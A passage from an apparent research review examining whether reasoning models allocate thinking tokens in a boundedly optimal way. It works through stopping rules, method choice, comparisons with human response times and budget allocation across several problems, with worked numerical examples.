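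A statistical test on GPT-4o's results favoured an error rate that grows with depth. But depth here means the length of the shortest solution, and puzzles with longer solutions may be harder at every step, which Wu and colleagues' theory allows. Most of the proposed mechanism is also unmeasured. Guo and colleagues measured how widely the models spread their attention over earlier text, and calculated that the increase in this spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their formula requires.

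They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 solutions of the best length, which raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. They present this as evidence against the view that models simply prefer the wrong length, but acknowledge that Wu and colleagues never predicted a particular gain from such training and that one small model can't settle the matter. The two sources of error may well act together.

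They also found that asking the models to reason at greater length raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on puzzles that needed more than 20 moves. If the request did lengthen the reasoning traces, a model loses almost no accuracy by giving up early on such puzzles. Access to an exact solver, by contrast, raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

### One price for both

R1 wrote less on puzzles that were too large for it and far more on questions that had no answer. The first result suggests a high penalty per token and the second a low one, so no single penalty seems to fit both.

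The same token penalty could explain both giving up on the nine-disk puzzle and writing at length about questions with no answer. On the estimates above, giving up on the puzzle makes sense if the penalty is more than about 0.006 of the reward per thousand tokens. On GSM8K problems with a missing number, R1 wrote roughly 3,100 tokens after it first expressed doubt, for a total penalty of about 0.02 at that rate. Continuing was therefore worthwhile if it had at least a 2% chance of earning the reward. For the undefined formulas, where R1 wrote 4,757 tokens, the chance would have to be about 3%. After training in which nearly every question had an answer, a model might well behave as if the chance were that high.

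The same penalty on effort can thus explain both behaviours, but only if we assume a belief that nobody has measured and a reward that gives nothing for declining to answer. If a user would accept "the question leaves out a number" as a right answer, R1 should have stopped soon after it identified the missing number.

An experimenter could test whether R1 adjusts its effort to the chance that a question has no answer by stating in the prompt that 1%, 50% or 95% of the questions lack a premise, while keeping the penalty per token and the reward the same. Under the earlier assumptions, the longest worthwhile search on a defective question is 9.2 thousand tokens at 1%, 4.6 thousand at 50% and 1.7 thousand at 95%. If the length of R1's traces hardly changed, habit would explain its persistence better than a reasonable bet on finding an answer.

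## Choosing between methods of solution

A thinker can also save effort by choosing a cheaper method. If method m solves problem x with probability p_m(x) and takes k_m(x) tokens, the best method is the one with the largest

R·p_m(x) − c·k_m(x)

where R is the reward for a right answer and c the token price. Nobody knows these quantities before starting. Oh and Gobet describe how Lieder and Griffiths dealt with this in 2017: their thinker learns from experience which kinds of problem suit which method.

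Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) claim in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that language models choose methods this way even though their training did not reward them for saving effort. If so, bounded optimality would predict behaviour that developers did not ask for.

### Two ways to find a pair

In the variable attribution task, a model receives the results of several trials. Each trial lists the values (0 or 1) of N variables and an output that depends on only two of them. The model is also given the rule, such as AND (the output is 1 if both variables are 1) or XOR (the output is 1 if exactly one of them is), and has to name the pair. It can test one pair at a time against the trials until one fits them all, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial contradicts.

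Here is a small example with six variables and therefore fifteen possible pairs. The right pair is C and E.

| Trial | A | B | C | D | E | F | Output if AND | Output if XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under AND, a thinker who tests pairs in alphabetical order reaches CE on the eleventh attempt, after comparing pairs with trials fifteen times. Elimination is much quicker. Both variables in the correct pair must be 1 whenever the output is 1, so the first trial rules out A, D and F, and the second rules out B. That leaves only C and E, without the thinker having to test any pairs.

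Under XOR, an output of 0 means that the two variables are equal. The first trial leaves six pairs (BC, BE, CE, AD, AF and DF), which together still include every variable, so the thinker has to keep a list of pairs. The second trial leaves AF and CE, and the third leaves CE. Eliminating pairs this way takes 15 + 6 + 2 = 23 comparisons, while testing pairs in order takes 18. Both methods involve the same comparisons in a different order, but testing can stop at the right pair.

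Hu, Roshan and Varma give a different reason why elimination is less worthwhile for XOR, which is that each trial rules out few pairs. But with random inputs, an XOR trial rules out more pairs on average than an AND trial does. It contradicts half of the wrong pairs, while an AND trial contradicts between a quarter and three-eighths of them. Elimination helps with AND because one trial in four has an output of 1, which rules out whole variables. All three AND trials in the example are of this kind, so it makes elimination look more effective for AND than it usually is. XOR also has a shortcut that fits neither description. When every output is 0, a solver can look for two identical columns.

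### The shift to elimination

The researchers generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables, 300 for each of ten rules. Four rules resemble AND, giving an output of 1 for one of the four input combinations. Four resemble OR, giving an output of 1 for three combinations. The other two are XOR and its opposite, XNOR. Each puzzle included the minimum number of trials needed to identify the pair, plus up to five more. The researchers tested two reasoning models, R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, and their instruction-tuned counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct. Another language model, Kimi-K2, classified the method used in each response. Its classifications matched the researchers' own on 86% of the 100 responses they had labelled by hand.

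With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs, and they shifted to elimination as the number of variables grew. On XOR and XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less, and the Qwen models almost always kept testing pairs.

A logistic regression predicting the odds that a response uses elimination gave coefficients of 1.02 for the logarithm of the number of pairs and −0.15 for the number of trials. If the logarithm is natural, going from 3 variables to 16 multiplies the odds by about 43 at an average number of trials, while each extra trial lowers them by 14%. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero when the predictors don't help, was 0.16. It was 0.147 with the number of pairs alone, so including the number of trials improved the fit very little. The regression has no term for the rule, although the contrast between AND and XOR is the most interesting part of the result.

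The judge's errors probably didn't create the shift. Random errors would make it less clear. Responses get longer as the number of variables grows, so a judge that mistook long responses for elimination could produce the shift, but the judge classed XOR responses as elimination least often even though they were the longest. R1's token use also suggests a change of method, because its responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables, far more slowly than the number of pairs, which rises from 3 to 120.

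### Whether the models were saving effort

Hu, Roshan and Varma argued for how demanding each of the two methods is but did not measure it. They consider elimination demanding because it burdens working memory. People have to hold the surviving pairs in mind, but a reasoning model can write the list into its trace, which the researchers compare to an external workspace, and look back at it. The model has to use tokens to write the list and may make errors in reading it back.

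Their explanation of the trial effect is also too flexible. They say that extra trials make pruning less valuable, so the models return to testing pairs. But extra trials also make an AND puzzle more likely to contain a trial with an output of 1, which favours elimination. They could have explained a positive coefficient just as easily, and Bowers and Davis complained about this kind of freedom.

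A reward for correct answers could produce the shift even without a penalty for using tokens. A model that tests 120 pairs has many chances to make a mistake, so the reward would favour the shorter method, much as rewarding correct answers moved Wu and colleagues' small model towards five-step sums. The shift would still be boundedly optimal for the training objective, but it would not be evidence that the models economise on tokens.

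The models may instead have learned a habit from text, in which people list the cases when there are few and work by elimination when there are many. The instruction-tuned models also shifted, which the researchers take as a sign that resource rationality comes with written reasoning itself. This shift fits the habit explanation equally well, because all four models learned from large amounts of human text. The researchers concede that reasoning length may reflect limits on keeping track of earlier results rather than a deliberate allocation of effort.

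Measuring each method separately would settle much of this. An experimenter would tell each model to solve the same puzzles by testing pairs and then by elimination, several times each, and record tokens and accuracy for every rule and size. If the weight given to each token relative to accuracy is the same for all puzzles, the formula above then predicts the size at which the model should switch methods under each rule. The experimenter can compare this prediction with what the model does when left to choose. The effort setting has to stay fixed, since changing it may also change the method.

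In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) compared imposed methods with free choice in small models. On puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, Phi-4 was right 45–49% of the time with each of four imposed methods and 47% of the time when free to choose. At least one of the four methods worked on 83% of puzzles, so they conclude that the model fails to pick the best one. But even if every method suited every puzzle equally well, four independent attempts at those success rates would produce at least one right answer 92% of the time. Only repeated runs of each method on the same puzzle could show whether the method suited the puzzle or succeeded by chance. The experiment also left out token counts, and Phi-4 did not always follow the imposed method, using one in 99% of responses and another in 55%.

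Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) did count tokens in *StyleBench*. They also tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose among five styles of reasoning. Training it to imitate good choices left it with a fixed preference, whereas reinforcement learning with a penalty for tokens in the reward made its choices more adaptive. This is some evidence against the idea that good selection arises automatically, although the two kinds of training differed in more than the penalty.

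Models don't always take the shorter route. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Creativity or Brute Force?* that models including o3 and R1 sometimes searched through possibilities on brainteasers that people had solved with an insight. The models did this more often when they couldn't accurately summarise the human solution. They may therefore have been unable to find the insight, in which case the longer search isn't evidence against bounded optimality.

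Sticking to a familiar method that no longer applies is harder to reconcile with bounded optimality. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence. This method is longer and gives the wrong answer, so it is the worse choice however tokens are weighed against accuracy. On 34 altered AIME problems, QwQ-32B scored 49% and a Qwen model without reasoning training scored 59%, counting only responses in which the model had recognised the altered condition. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is uncertain.

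### What was common in training

A second kind of rational analysis starts from the training text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues followed Anderson in asking what problem a system had adapted to solve, which for a language model is predicting the next word of Internet text. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task, the answer or the input is common in such text, even where frequency does not affect which answer is correct. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

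Those results are now dated, and so is the follow-up on an early version of o1, but the follow-up was the first to apply the idea to effort. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 used more tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks they tried. They also compared common and rare versions of five tasks, and on two of them, ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version. Its accuracy on acronyms was 100% for the common version, which uses the first letter of each word, and 99.9% for the rare version, which uses the second.

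Taking second letters requires no more steps than taking first letters, so an analysis of the task alone predicts equal effort. Bounded optimality is consistent with o1 using more tokens for second letters if o1 needs them to reach 99.9% accuracy. Cutting its reasoning traces short would test this, but OpenAI revealed only the length of the traces.

Later work gives qualified support to the importance of familiarity. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Stechly and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on 500,000 mazes of one type to imitate the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. On new mazes of that type, the length of its traces followed the amount of search that A* needs. On grids without walls, it found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of only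 0.02 between trace length and difficulty on unfamiliar mazes. The network had no reinforcement learning, so it is a poor stand-in for o1. Still, the results show that a network can learn to match effort to difficulty through imitation alone, and that this match can fail when problems look different from those in training.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, combine familiarity and effort in one theory. They study questions such as whether Leo is taller than Zoe, given a chain of comparisons that connects them. A person or neural network that has already learned everyone's rank can compare two ranks in a single step, and the comparison is easier the further apart the ranks are. If they have only the chain, they must follow it link by link, which takes longer and leads to more errors as the distance grows. Learning ranks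 takes a lot of effort at first but makes later comparisons easy, so it suits familiar items, while following the chain suits new ones.

The token counts are consistent with this. In 18 of 19 language models, questions about new relations took more reasoning than questions about familiar ones, such as which country has more people, and the amount rose with the distance between items. However, the familiar questions gave no chain of relations to follow, and the new ones were about people whose ranks the models could not have learned beforehand. Each kind of question therefore left only one workable method. The researchers also trained small networks, which did face a conflict when the stated order reversed one they had learned. Without reasoning, these networks answered from memory, and they needed more reasoning steps to follow the stated order when the items were further apart.

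### A simple operation that stays costly

If models learn to do familiar work with little effort, counting should take almost none. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models between 20 and 60 letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Answers given without reasoning were on average about as good as guesses and depended too heavily on the last few letters. Reasoning improved the answers, and in the traces the researchers examined, the models recounted the letters in writing.

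The number of reasoning tokens rose markedly with the number of letters and fell only slightly as the gap between the two counts widened. Xue and colleagues interpret this as a failure to economise, since people and animals learn to do such tasks automatically, while these models work through them again every time. But a wider gap would save even an efficient counter little work, so the weak effect of the gap is not evidence of waste. A counter can stop once the lead exceeds the number of letters left. With 40 evenly mixed target letters, that happens after about 38 letters when the gap is 5% of the total and after about 33 when it is 20%, a saving of only an eighth.

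Practice within a conversation didn't help. Over ten games, the models' direct answers became more confident and less accurate. The models were told only whether each answer was right, and their weights didn't change, so the result doesn't show whether training could make counting automatic.

There may be a limit to how much training can shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* proves such a limit for a closely related task, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. If a model can use only a fixed amount of information to produce each new token, the reasoning it needs grows at least in proportion to the length of the string. With a shorter trace, the model could get the same information at every step from two strings with different answers. The theorem describes how the requirement grows but doesn't give the number of tokens needed for 40 letters. But if real models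 have this limit, using more tokens for more letters is not a failure of bounded optimality. Some of those tokens may still be wasted, since the same paper finds that leading reasoning models often use substantially more than the minimum.

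## Thinking length in models and thinking time in people

Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have given people fairly good rules for how long to think. If training has done the same for reasoning models, people and models should think longest about roughly the same problems. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) found that they do.

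The researchers used seven tasks: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, comparisons along a chain of relations, intuitive judgements about short stories, and the visual puzzles of ARC. An ARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the amount of reasoning, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' account of the study, *The cost of thinking* (2025).

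*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces correlated with people's response times at 0.57 on average within each task, and at 0.97 across the task averages. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most, for both people and models. The 0.97 rests on only seven task averages, but its 95% interval still runs from about 0.80 to above 0.99. The 0.57 is less impressive, since a correlation of that size leaves about two-thirds of the variation between problems unexplained.

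Bounded optimality predicts a match of this kind if people and models find the same problems hard, even if they put very different prices on thinking. But any theory in which harder problems take more steps predicts the same thing, and most of these tasks are too easy to show whether effort falls once success becomes unlikely. On the six tasks other than ARC, people were right 72–96% of the time and R1 89–100%, by the figures in Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*

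### The dispute in PNAS

The study appeared in the journal PNAS, which published three critical letters in 2026. De Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared a bird with a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, for example, but one flies and the other drives. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical fact that needs explaining. Hu and Wang summarise their position as a claim about what is rational for a problem-solver, not about the algorithm that people or models use. This answers Dujmović's objection, and bounded optimality also allows different mechanisms. But a claim about rationality needs evidence that the effort was worthwhile, which a correlation with response times doesn't provide.

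In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence by varying the length of the traces. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks, under conditions ranging from no trace to high effort. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. They argue that if the correlations reflected human-like reasoning, longer traces should have improved performance and shorter ones impaired it.

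The lack of improvement is weak evidence, because extra reasoning can't do much for a model that is already right nearly every time. Removing the trace did no harm, which more strongly suggests that the model didn't need most of its reasoning on those tasks, unless it did the working in its answer instead, as the Qwen model did in Ehab and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, averages 95.9% on the six tasks other than ARC, compared with R1's 97.2%. If the reasoning tokens don't improve accuracy, the value of computation can't explain why their number rises and falls with people's response times.

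Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learned the pattern from training data in which harder problems come with longer solutions. They add that, in a set of twelve sums, gpt-oss-120b wrote about as many tokens for the two-digit sums as for the single-digit ones, although people took longer on the two-digit sums.

De Varda and colleagues replied that traces do get longer with several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. Hu and Wang ran the same kind of test on two gpt-oss models with 168 arithmetic problems. They compared subtraction with addition, problems that need carrying with problems that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. The harder kind took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. However, they tested each model at three effort settings, which hardly changed the length of its arithmetic traces, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16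 comparisons repeated three times. Extra numbers and digits also make the question longer, so a model that merely restates the question will write more.

Carrying is a better test because it hardly changes the length of the question. It reliably increased both people's response times and the larger model's token counts when the sums were in digits, but had no reliable effect on either when they were in words. A general habit of writing more about longer questions can't explain this. A model could still have learned from worked examples that carrying takes an extra line, so the result doesn't rule out Vankov and colleagues' explanation.

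Hu argued in a letter that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next tokens without describing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues accepted that traces, like people's reports of their own thinking, need not be a transparent record. De Varda had already told MIT that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

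For a theory of effort, whether the text still affects the answer matters more than whether it describes the computation. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models often keep writing after a classifier can read their final answer from their hidden states, and that how often this happens varies with task difficulty. Ending traces at that point saved up to 68% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. Token counts therefore combine reasoning that leads to an answer with text written after the answer is settled, and either part could produce the match with people's thinking times.

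### What distilled models inherit

If models learn how long to write by copying solutions, the thinking length of a model that copies R1's traces should match people's thinking time as R1's does. Hu, Peng and colleagues tested this on the six tasks other than ARC. They compared R1 with six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate its traces. They also ran the six models' conventional counterparts, which had not learned from R1's traces.

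The average correlation with people's response times was 0.64 for R1 but only 0.34 for the distilled models. The distilled models' conventional counterparts reached 0.53, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.56. The distilled models answered 90.0% of questions correctly, compared with 85.7% for their counterparts, so they did learn something useful from the traces. But they did not learn which problems R1 wrote most about. Across problems, their trace lengths correlated with R1's at 0.32, slightly lower than their counterparts' 0.39.

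The researchers conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation loses it. But the conventional models achieved most of R1's match without being reasoning models, which is a problem for this conclusion. R1 is also far larger than the distilled models, so the fairest comparison is between 0.34 and 0.53, which holds size constant and does show that distillation weakened the match.

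Their explanation of the drop can't be right, however. They propose that distilled models' responses are about 2.44 times as long as their counterparts', regardless of the problem. But they calculated the correlations from the logarithms of the token counts, and multiplying every count by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, so the correlation would have stayed at 0.53. Distillation must have lengthened responses by different factors on different problems, which the average multiplier doesn't show.

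In Palod and colleagues' maze experiment, imitation matched effort to difficulty only on familiar mazes. This suggests another explanation, which is that distilled models may follow R1's pattern only on problems like those they trained on. That would be evidence against copying as the full explanation of R1's match, but copying could still explain part of it.

A model whose thinking length matches people's thinking time less closely may still be boundedly optimal. A small model should write most on the problems where further reasoning most improves its own chance of success, and these may differ from the problems that take people longest. Testing whether distillation made the models' effort less sensible would require measuring how each model's chance of success changes with reasoning length, both before and after distillation.

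### Registering difficulty and allocating further work

When models think longer on the same problems that take people longer, this shows that both respond to the same differences in difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) calls this difficulty registration and distinguishes it from deliberation allocation, which is how a thinker distributes further work after running into difficulty. Two thinkers can agree perfectly about which puzzles are hard even if one soon gives up on a puzzle that is going badly and the other works on it until time runs out.

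To study allocation, Wang compared how long successful and failed attempts at the same problem took. Pooling attempts at different problems can reverse the result. Suppose that 100 people try an easy puzzle, and 90 solve it in two minutes while ten fail after one. Another 100 try a hard puzzle, and ten solve it in eight minutes while 90 fail after six. Successes took longer than failures on both puzzles, but in the pooled data failures average 5.5 minutes and successes 2.6, because most failures come from the hard puzzle. (Plots of accuracy against length are distorted in a similar way, because easy problems finish first.) Wang therefore used a regression that gives each problem its own constant, which removes whatever makes that problem slow for everybody.

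The data came from de Varda and colleagues' public release and covered six reasoning models. Wang left out arithmetic, on which the models made no errors. The table gives the difference in log duration between successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so a positive number means successes took longer.

| Task | People | Models | Models minus people, when fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
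| ARC (visual puzzles) | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

If the logarithms are natural, people's successful attempts at an ARC puzzle lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 24% shorter than their failed ones. The joint estimate of −0.66 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50) means that the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people.

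ARC is also the task where giving up would most often have made sense for the models. R1 got 237 of 298 scored puzzles wrong, and QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 wrong. Puzzles that took people longer still tended to produce longer traces, but the rank correlations between trace length and human response time were only 0.16 to 0.30.

People solve these puzzles by editing a grid, and the records of their edits show that some gave up early while others worked hard and still failed. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Adjusting for the number of edits halves the difference between successful and failed attempts.

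On intuitive reasoning, the differences have the same signs as on ARC, but the human difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.087). On relational reasoning, successes took longer than failures for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but the joint analysis implies that the models' failures took longer. The joint analysis estimates each problem's constant mostly from people, who supplied about 13,500 of the 13,900 observations. If a problem is unusually hard for models, the constant doesn't remove this extra difficulty, so the long traces on that problem show up as long failures. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither estimate deserves much weight.

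Each model gave only one answer per problem, which further weakens every estimate for the models. The data therefore don't allow a comparison of R1's successes with R1's failures on the same puzzle. The separate analysis of models instead compares, for example, R1's success on a puzzle with QwQ's failure on it. The puzzle may have been harder for QwQ, in which case QwQ's longer trace is difficulty registration again. For mathematics, the same-question comparisons in *Don't Overthink it* avoid this problem, and shorter traces do better there too.

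The human data have a similar gap, because the release doesn't identify participants. Careful people may take longer and also succeed more often. The longer times on successful attempts could therefore reflect differences between people rather than how any one person decides when to stop.

### Long failures under an optimal stopping rule

An optimal thinker can produce longer failed attempts than successful ones on the same problem. If future data confirm this pattern in models, it would not by itself show that they persist too long.

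As before, half the problems have no solution, and the thinker can't tell which ones but recognises a right answer on finding it. A right answer still earns a reward of 1, and every thousand tokens used still incurs a penalty of 0.01. But the thinker now finds the answer to a solvable problem at a constant rate of 0.2 per thousand tokens, which takes 5,000 tokens on average.

After t thousand tokens without success, the probability that the problem is solvable has fallen from one half to

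s(t) = e^(−0.2t) / (1 + e^(−0.2t))

The next thousand tokens bring success at a rate of 0.2·s(t), so the thinker should continue as long as this is more than 0.01, or until s(t) reaches 5%. At that point e^(−0.2t) = 1/19, which gives

t = 5·ln 19 ≈ 14.7

The best rule is therefore to give up after about 14,700 tokens. Because s(t) only falls as the search continues, a search that is no longer worth continuing won't become worthwhile again.

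Under this rule, every failure lasts 14,700 tokens and every success is shorter, averaging about 4,200. The same pattern holds within a single solvable problem, where one attempt in nineteen runs to 14,700 tokens and fails, while the rest succeed sooner. A sensible search runs long when it finds nothing, so long failures don't by themselves refute optimal stopping. Wang makes the same point more generally, noting that a thinker has to judge the value of continuing before knowing the outcome.

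The human pattern is then the one that needs explaining, and it could arise because people value their time differently. For someone whose time is worth 0.1 per unit instead of 0.01, this search isn't worth starting. Suppose half the people who meet a solvable problem value their time at the higher rate and give up at once, while the other half follow the rule above, with one unit of time in place of each thousand tokens. Failures then last 0.7 units on average and successes 4.2, even though everyone stops optimally. So we can't tell from the direction of the difference whether people or models stop at the right time.

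On ARC, failed traces contained about 0.43 more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", per thousand characters than successful traces of the same length. This fits a search in which success looks less and less likely. On relational problems, the share of five-word sequences that were repeated was about seven percentage points higher in failed traces. Repetition is harder to justify, since going over the same words is unlikely to produce a new answer.

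### Random token budgets

To find out whether the extra reasoning is worthwhile, Wang proposes an experiment that randomly assigns token budgets to runs of the same model on the same problem. The experimenter would collect several answers at each budget and ask for the final answer in the same way, whether the model had finished or the budget had run out. The quantity to estimate is

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

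where do(B = b) means that the experimenter sets the budget B to b tokens. This is a success curve. Random assignment matters because traces that grow long naturally tend to come from attempts that are going badly, whereas a randomly assigned budget has nothing to do with how an attempt is going.

The budget experiment could distinguish the optimal thinker from one that searches for too long. Suppose a second thinker faces the same mix of problems but gives up only after 30,000 tokens. Its failures are also longer than its successes, so Wang's regression would give the same sign for both thinkers. Raising the second thinker's budget from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens increases accuracy by 11.6 percentage points and uses 3,100 more tokens on average. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, that is a gain of 0.116 against a penalty of 0.031. Raising the budget from 15,000 to 30,000 adds only 2.4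 points and uses 7,600 more tokens, a gain of 0.024 against a penalty of 0.076, so the second thinker is overthinking.

However, success curves for single problems could mislead. In the example, a solvable problem is worth pursuing for as long as it takes, and an unsolvable one is not worth any tokens. Judged one problem at a time, the optimal thinker gives up too early on some solvable problems and too late on every unsolvable one, even though no one could do better without knowing which problems are solvable. A fair test therefore has to average the curves over problems that the model can't tell apart, and identifying those problems requires measuring what the model can predict about its own chances of success.

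A budget also can't make a model continue after it stops on its own, so the experiment can detect overthinking but not stopping too soon. Detecting that would require forcing the model to continue, as suggested above for the nine-disk puzzle.

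## Several problems under one budget

When several problems share a limited token budget, a token used on one is unavailable for the others. This tests bounded optimality more strictly than a single question does, because a boundedly optimal model must require the same minimum expected benefit from another token on every problem.

### The best way to split a budget

Suppose that problem i is worth v_i points and that p_i(t) is its success curve. A solver with B tokens wants the split that maximises

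Σ v_i·p_i(t_i), subject to Σ t_i = B

If the last token spent on one problem adds more to the expected score than the last token spent on another, moving a token from the second to the first raises the total. At the best split no such move helps, so every problem that gets any tokens must satisfy

v_i·p_i′(t_i) = λ

where p_i′ is the slope of the success curve. The number λ, called the shadow price, is what one more token of budget would add to the score. A problem gets nothing if even its first token would add less than λ.

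Take two questions worth 1 and 4 points, both with the success curve 1 − e^(−t/5), and a budget of ten thousand tokens. The condition becomes

(1/5)·e^(−t₁/5) = (4/5)·e^(−t₂/5), which gives t₂ − t₁ = 5·ln 4 ≈ 6.9

| Split | Tokens for the 1-point question (thousands) | Tokens for the 4-point question (thousands) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3.53 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 3.16 |
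| Reversed | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.87 |

The difference of 6.9 thousand tokens stays the same however large the budget is, so point values matter most when the budget is small. With less than 6.9 thousand tokens, the solver should ignore the 1-point question.

This rule identifies the best split only if returns diminish from the first token. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports S-shaped success curves for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which almost never succeeds below a certain number of tokens. Suppose that two equally valuable problems each need six thousand tokens before there is any chance of success, and that the chance after that is 1 − e^(−(t−6)/2), where t is the number of tokens spent on the problem, in thousands. Splitting ten thousand tokens equally satisfies the rule, because the marginal return on both problems is zero, but it solves neither.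 Spending all ten thousand on one problem solves it 86% of the time.

Wan and colleagues built an allocator for such curves. A small separate model predicts how many tokens each problem needs, and a search then looks for a minimum gain in accuracy per token at which the total allocation matches the budget. Problems that can't reach that minimum get no tokens. On the tightest budgets, accuracy was up to three times that of an equal split. The paper wrongly states that exactly one such minimum always exists. In the two-problem example, each problem warrants either at least 9.5 thousand tokens or none, so no minimum brings the total to ten thousand. The gain in accuracy shows how much allocation can matter, but an outside program did the allocating, so the result isn't evidence of how models allocate tokens on their own.

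### Two questions and no limit

If there is no shared limit and every token carries the same penalty, the problems don't compete, so the best effort on two unrelated questions in one prompt is the sum of the best efforts on each. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested this on ten reasoning models with 250 pairs of MATH500 questions from different branches of mathematics. They sampled eight responses to each question alone and eight to each pair, then compared the tokens used on each pair with the sum for its two questions. Added up across pairs, the differences came to between 32% and 53% of the total tokens used on the separate questions.

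Some of this is sampling noise, because the measure counts every difference as positive. If the length of responses to a question has a standard deviation of 60% of its mean, a perfectly additive model would still score about 17%. The measure also doesn't distinguish pairs that got too many tokens from pairs that got too few. One printed example, though, clearly shows underthinking, even if using tokens carries no penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 always got two questions right when given them separately, using 2,177 tokens on one and 3,547 on the other. When given both together, it used 732 tokens and its accuracy fell to 25%.

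Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on correct responses, chosen so that the response length for each pair of problems was close to the sum of the lengths for the two problems separately. The deviation fell from 53% to 31%, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct responses raised accuracy only to 49.3%.

The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* takes its headline from another example in the paper, in which R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result. This example isn't typical of the results, because overall effort rose in all ten models as the researchers added steps to make questions harder. The article also says that accuracy dropped on the longer task, but in the paper it was lower on the question that only required squaring.

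### Exams with visible point values

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 and 20 mathematics questions. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and Pro. The prompt contained all the questions, their point values, the total token budget and an instruction to maximise the score. The model could work in any order and skip questions. It wrote one reasoning trace, which stopped when the budget ran out, and then gave its answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget. The budget was the same for all three exam lengths.

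To measure effort, the researchers assigned the text between one question's label and the next to the first of the two. They then calculated rank correlations within each exam and averaged them over the models:

| Effort compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

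Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran out of tokens before the end. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on 4.5 questions in the ten-question exams and 4.7 in the twenty-question ones.

The correlation with position is weaker evidence of bad allocation than it looks. It comes from exams where every question was worth ten points. If the budget covers only a few questions and the solver can't tell which are easy, starting at the top is as good as starting anywhere else.

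Ignoring point values is harder to defend, because the prompt includes them. Suppose that twenty equally hard questions have random values from 1 to 15, as in the exams used for the last row of the table, and that the budget is enough to solve four. Solving the first four earns 32 points on average, while solving the four most valuable earns about 55. If a solver worked only on the five most valuable questions and spent more tokens on the more valuable ones, the rank correlation between effort and value would be about 0.75. The best possible correlation is lower for real questions because they differ in difficulty, so comparing 0.75 with 0.11 somewhat exaggerates the failure.

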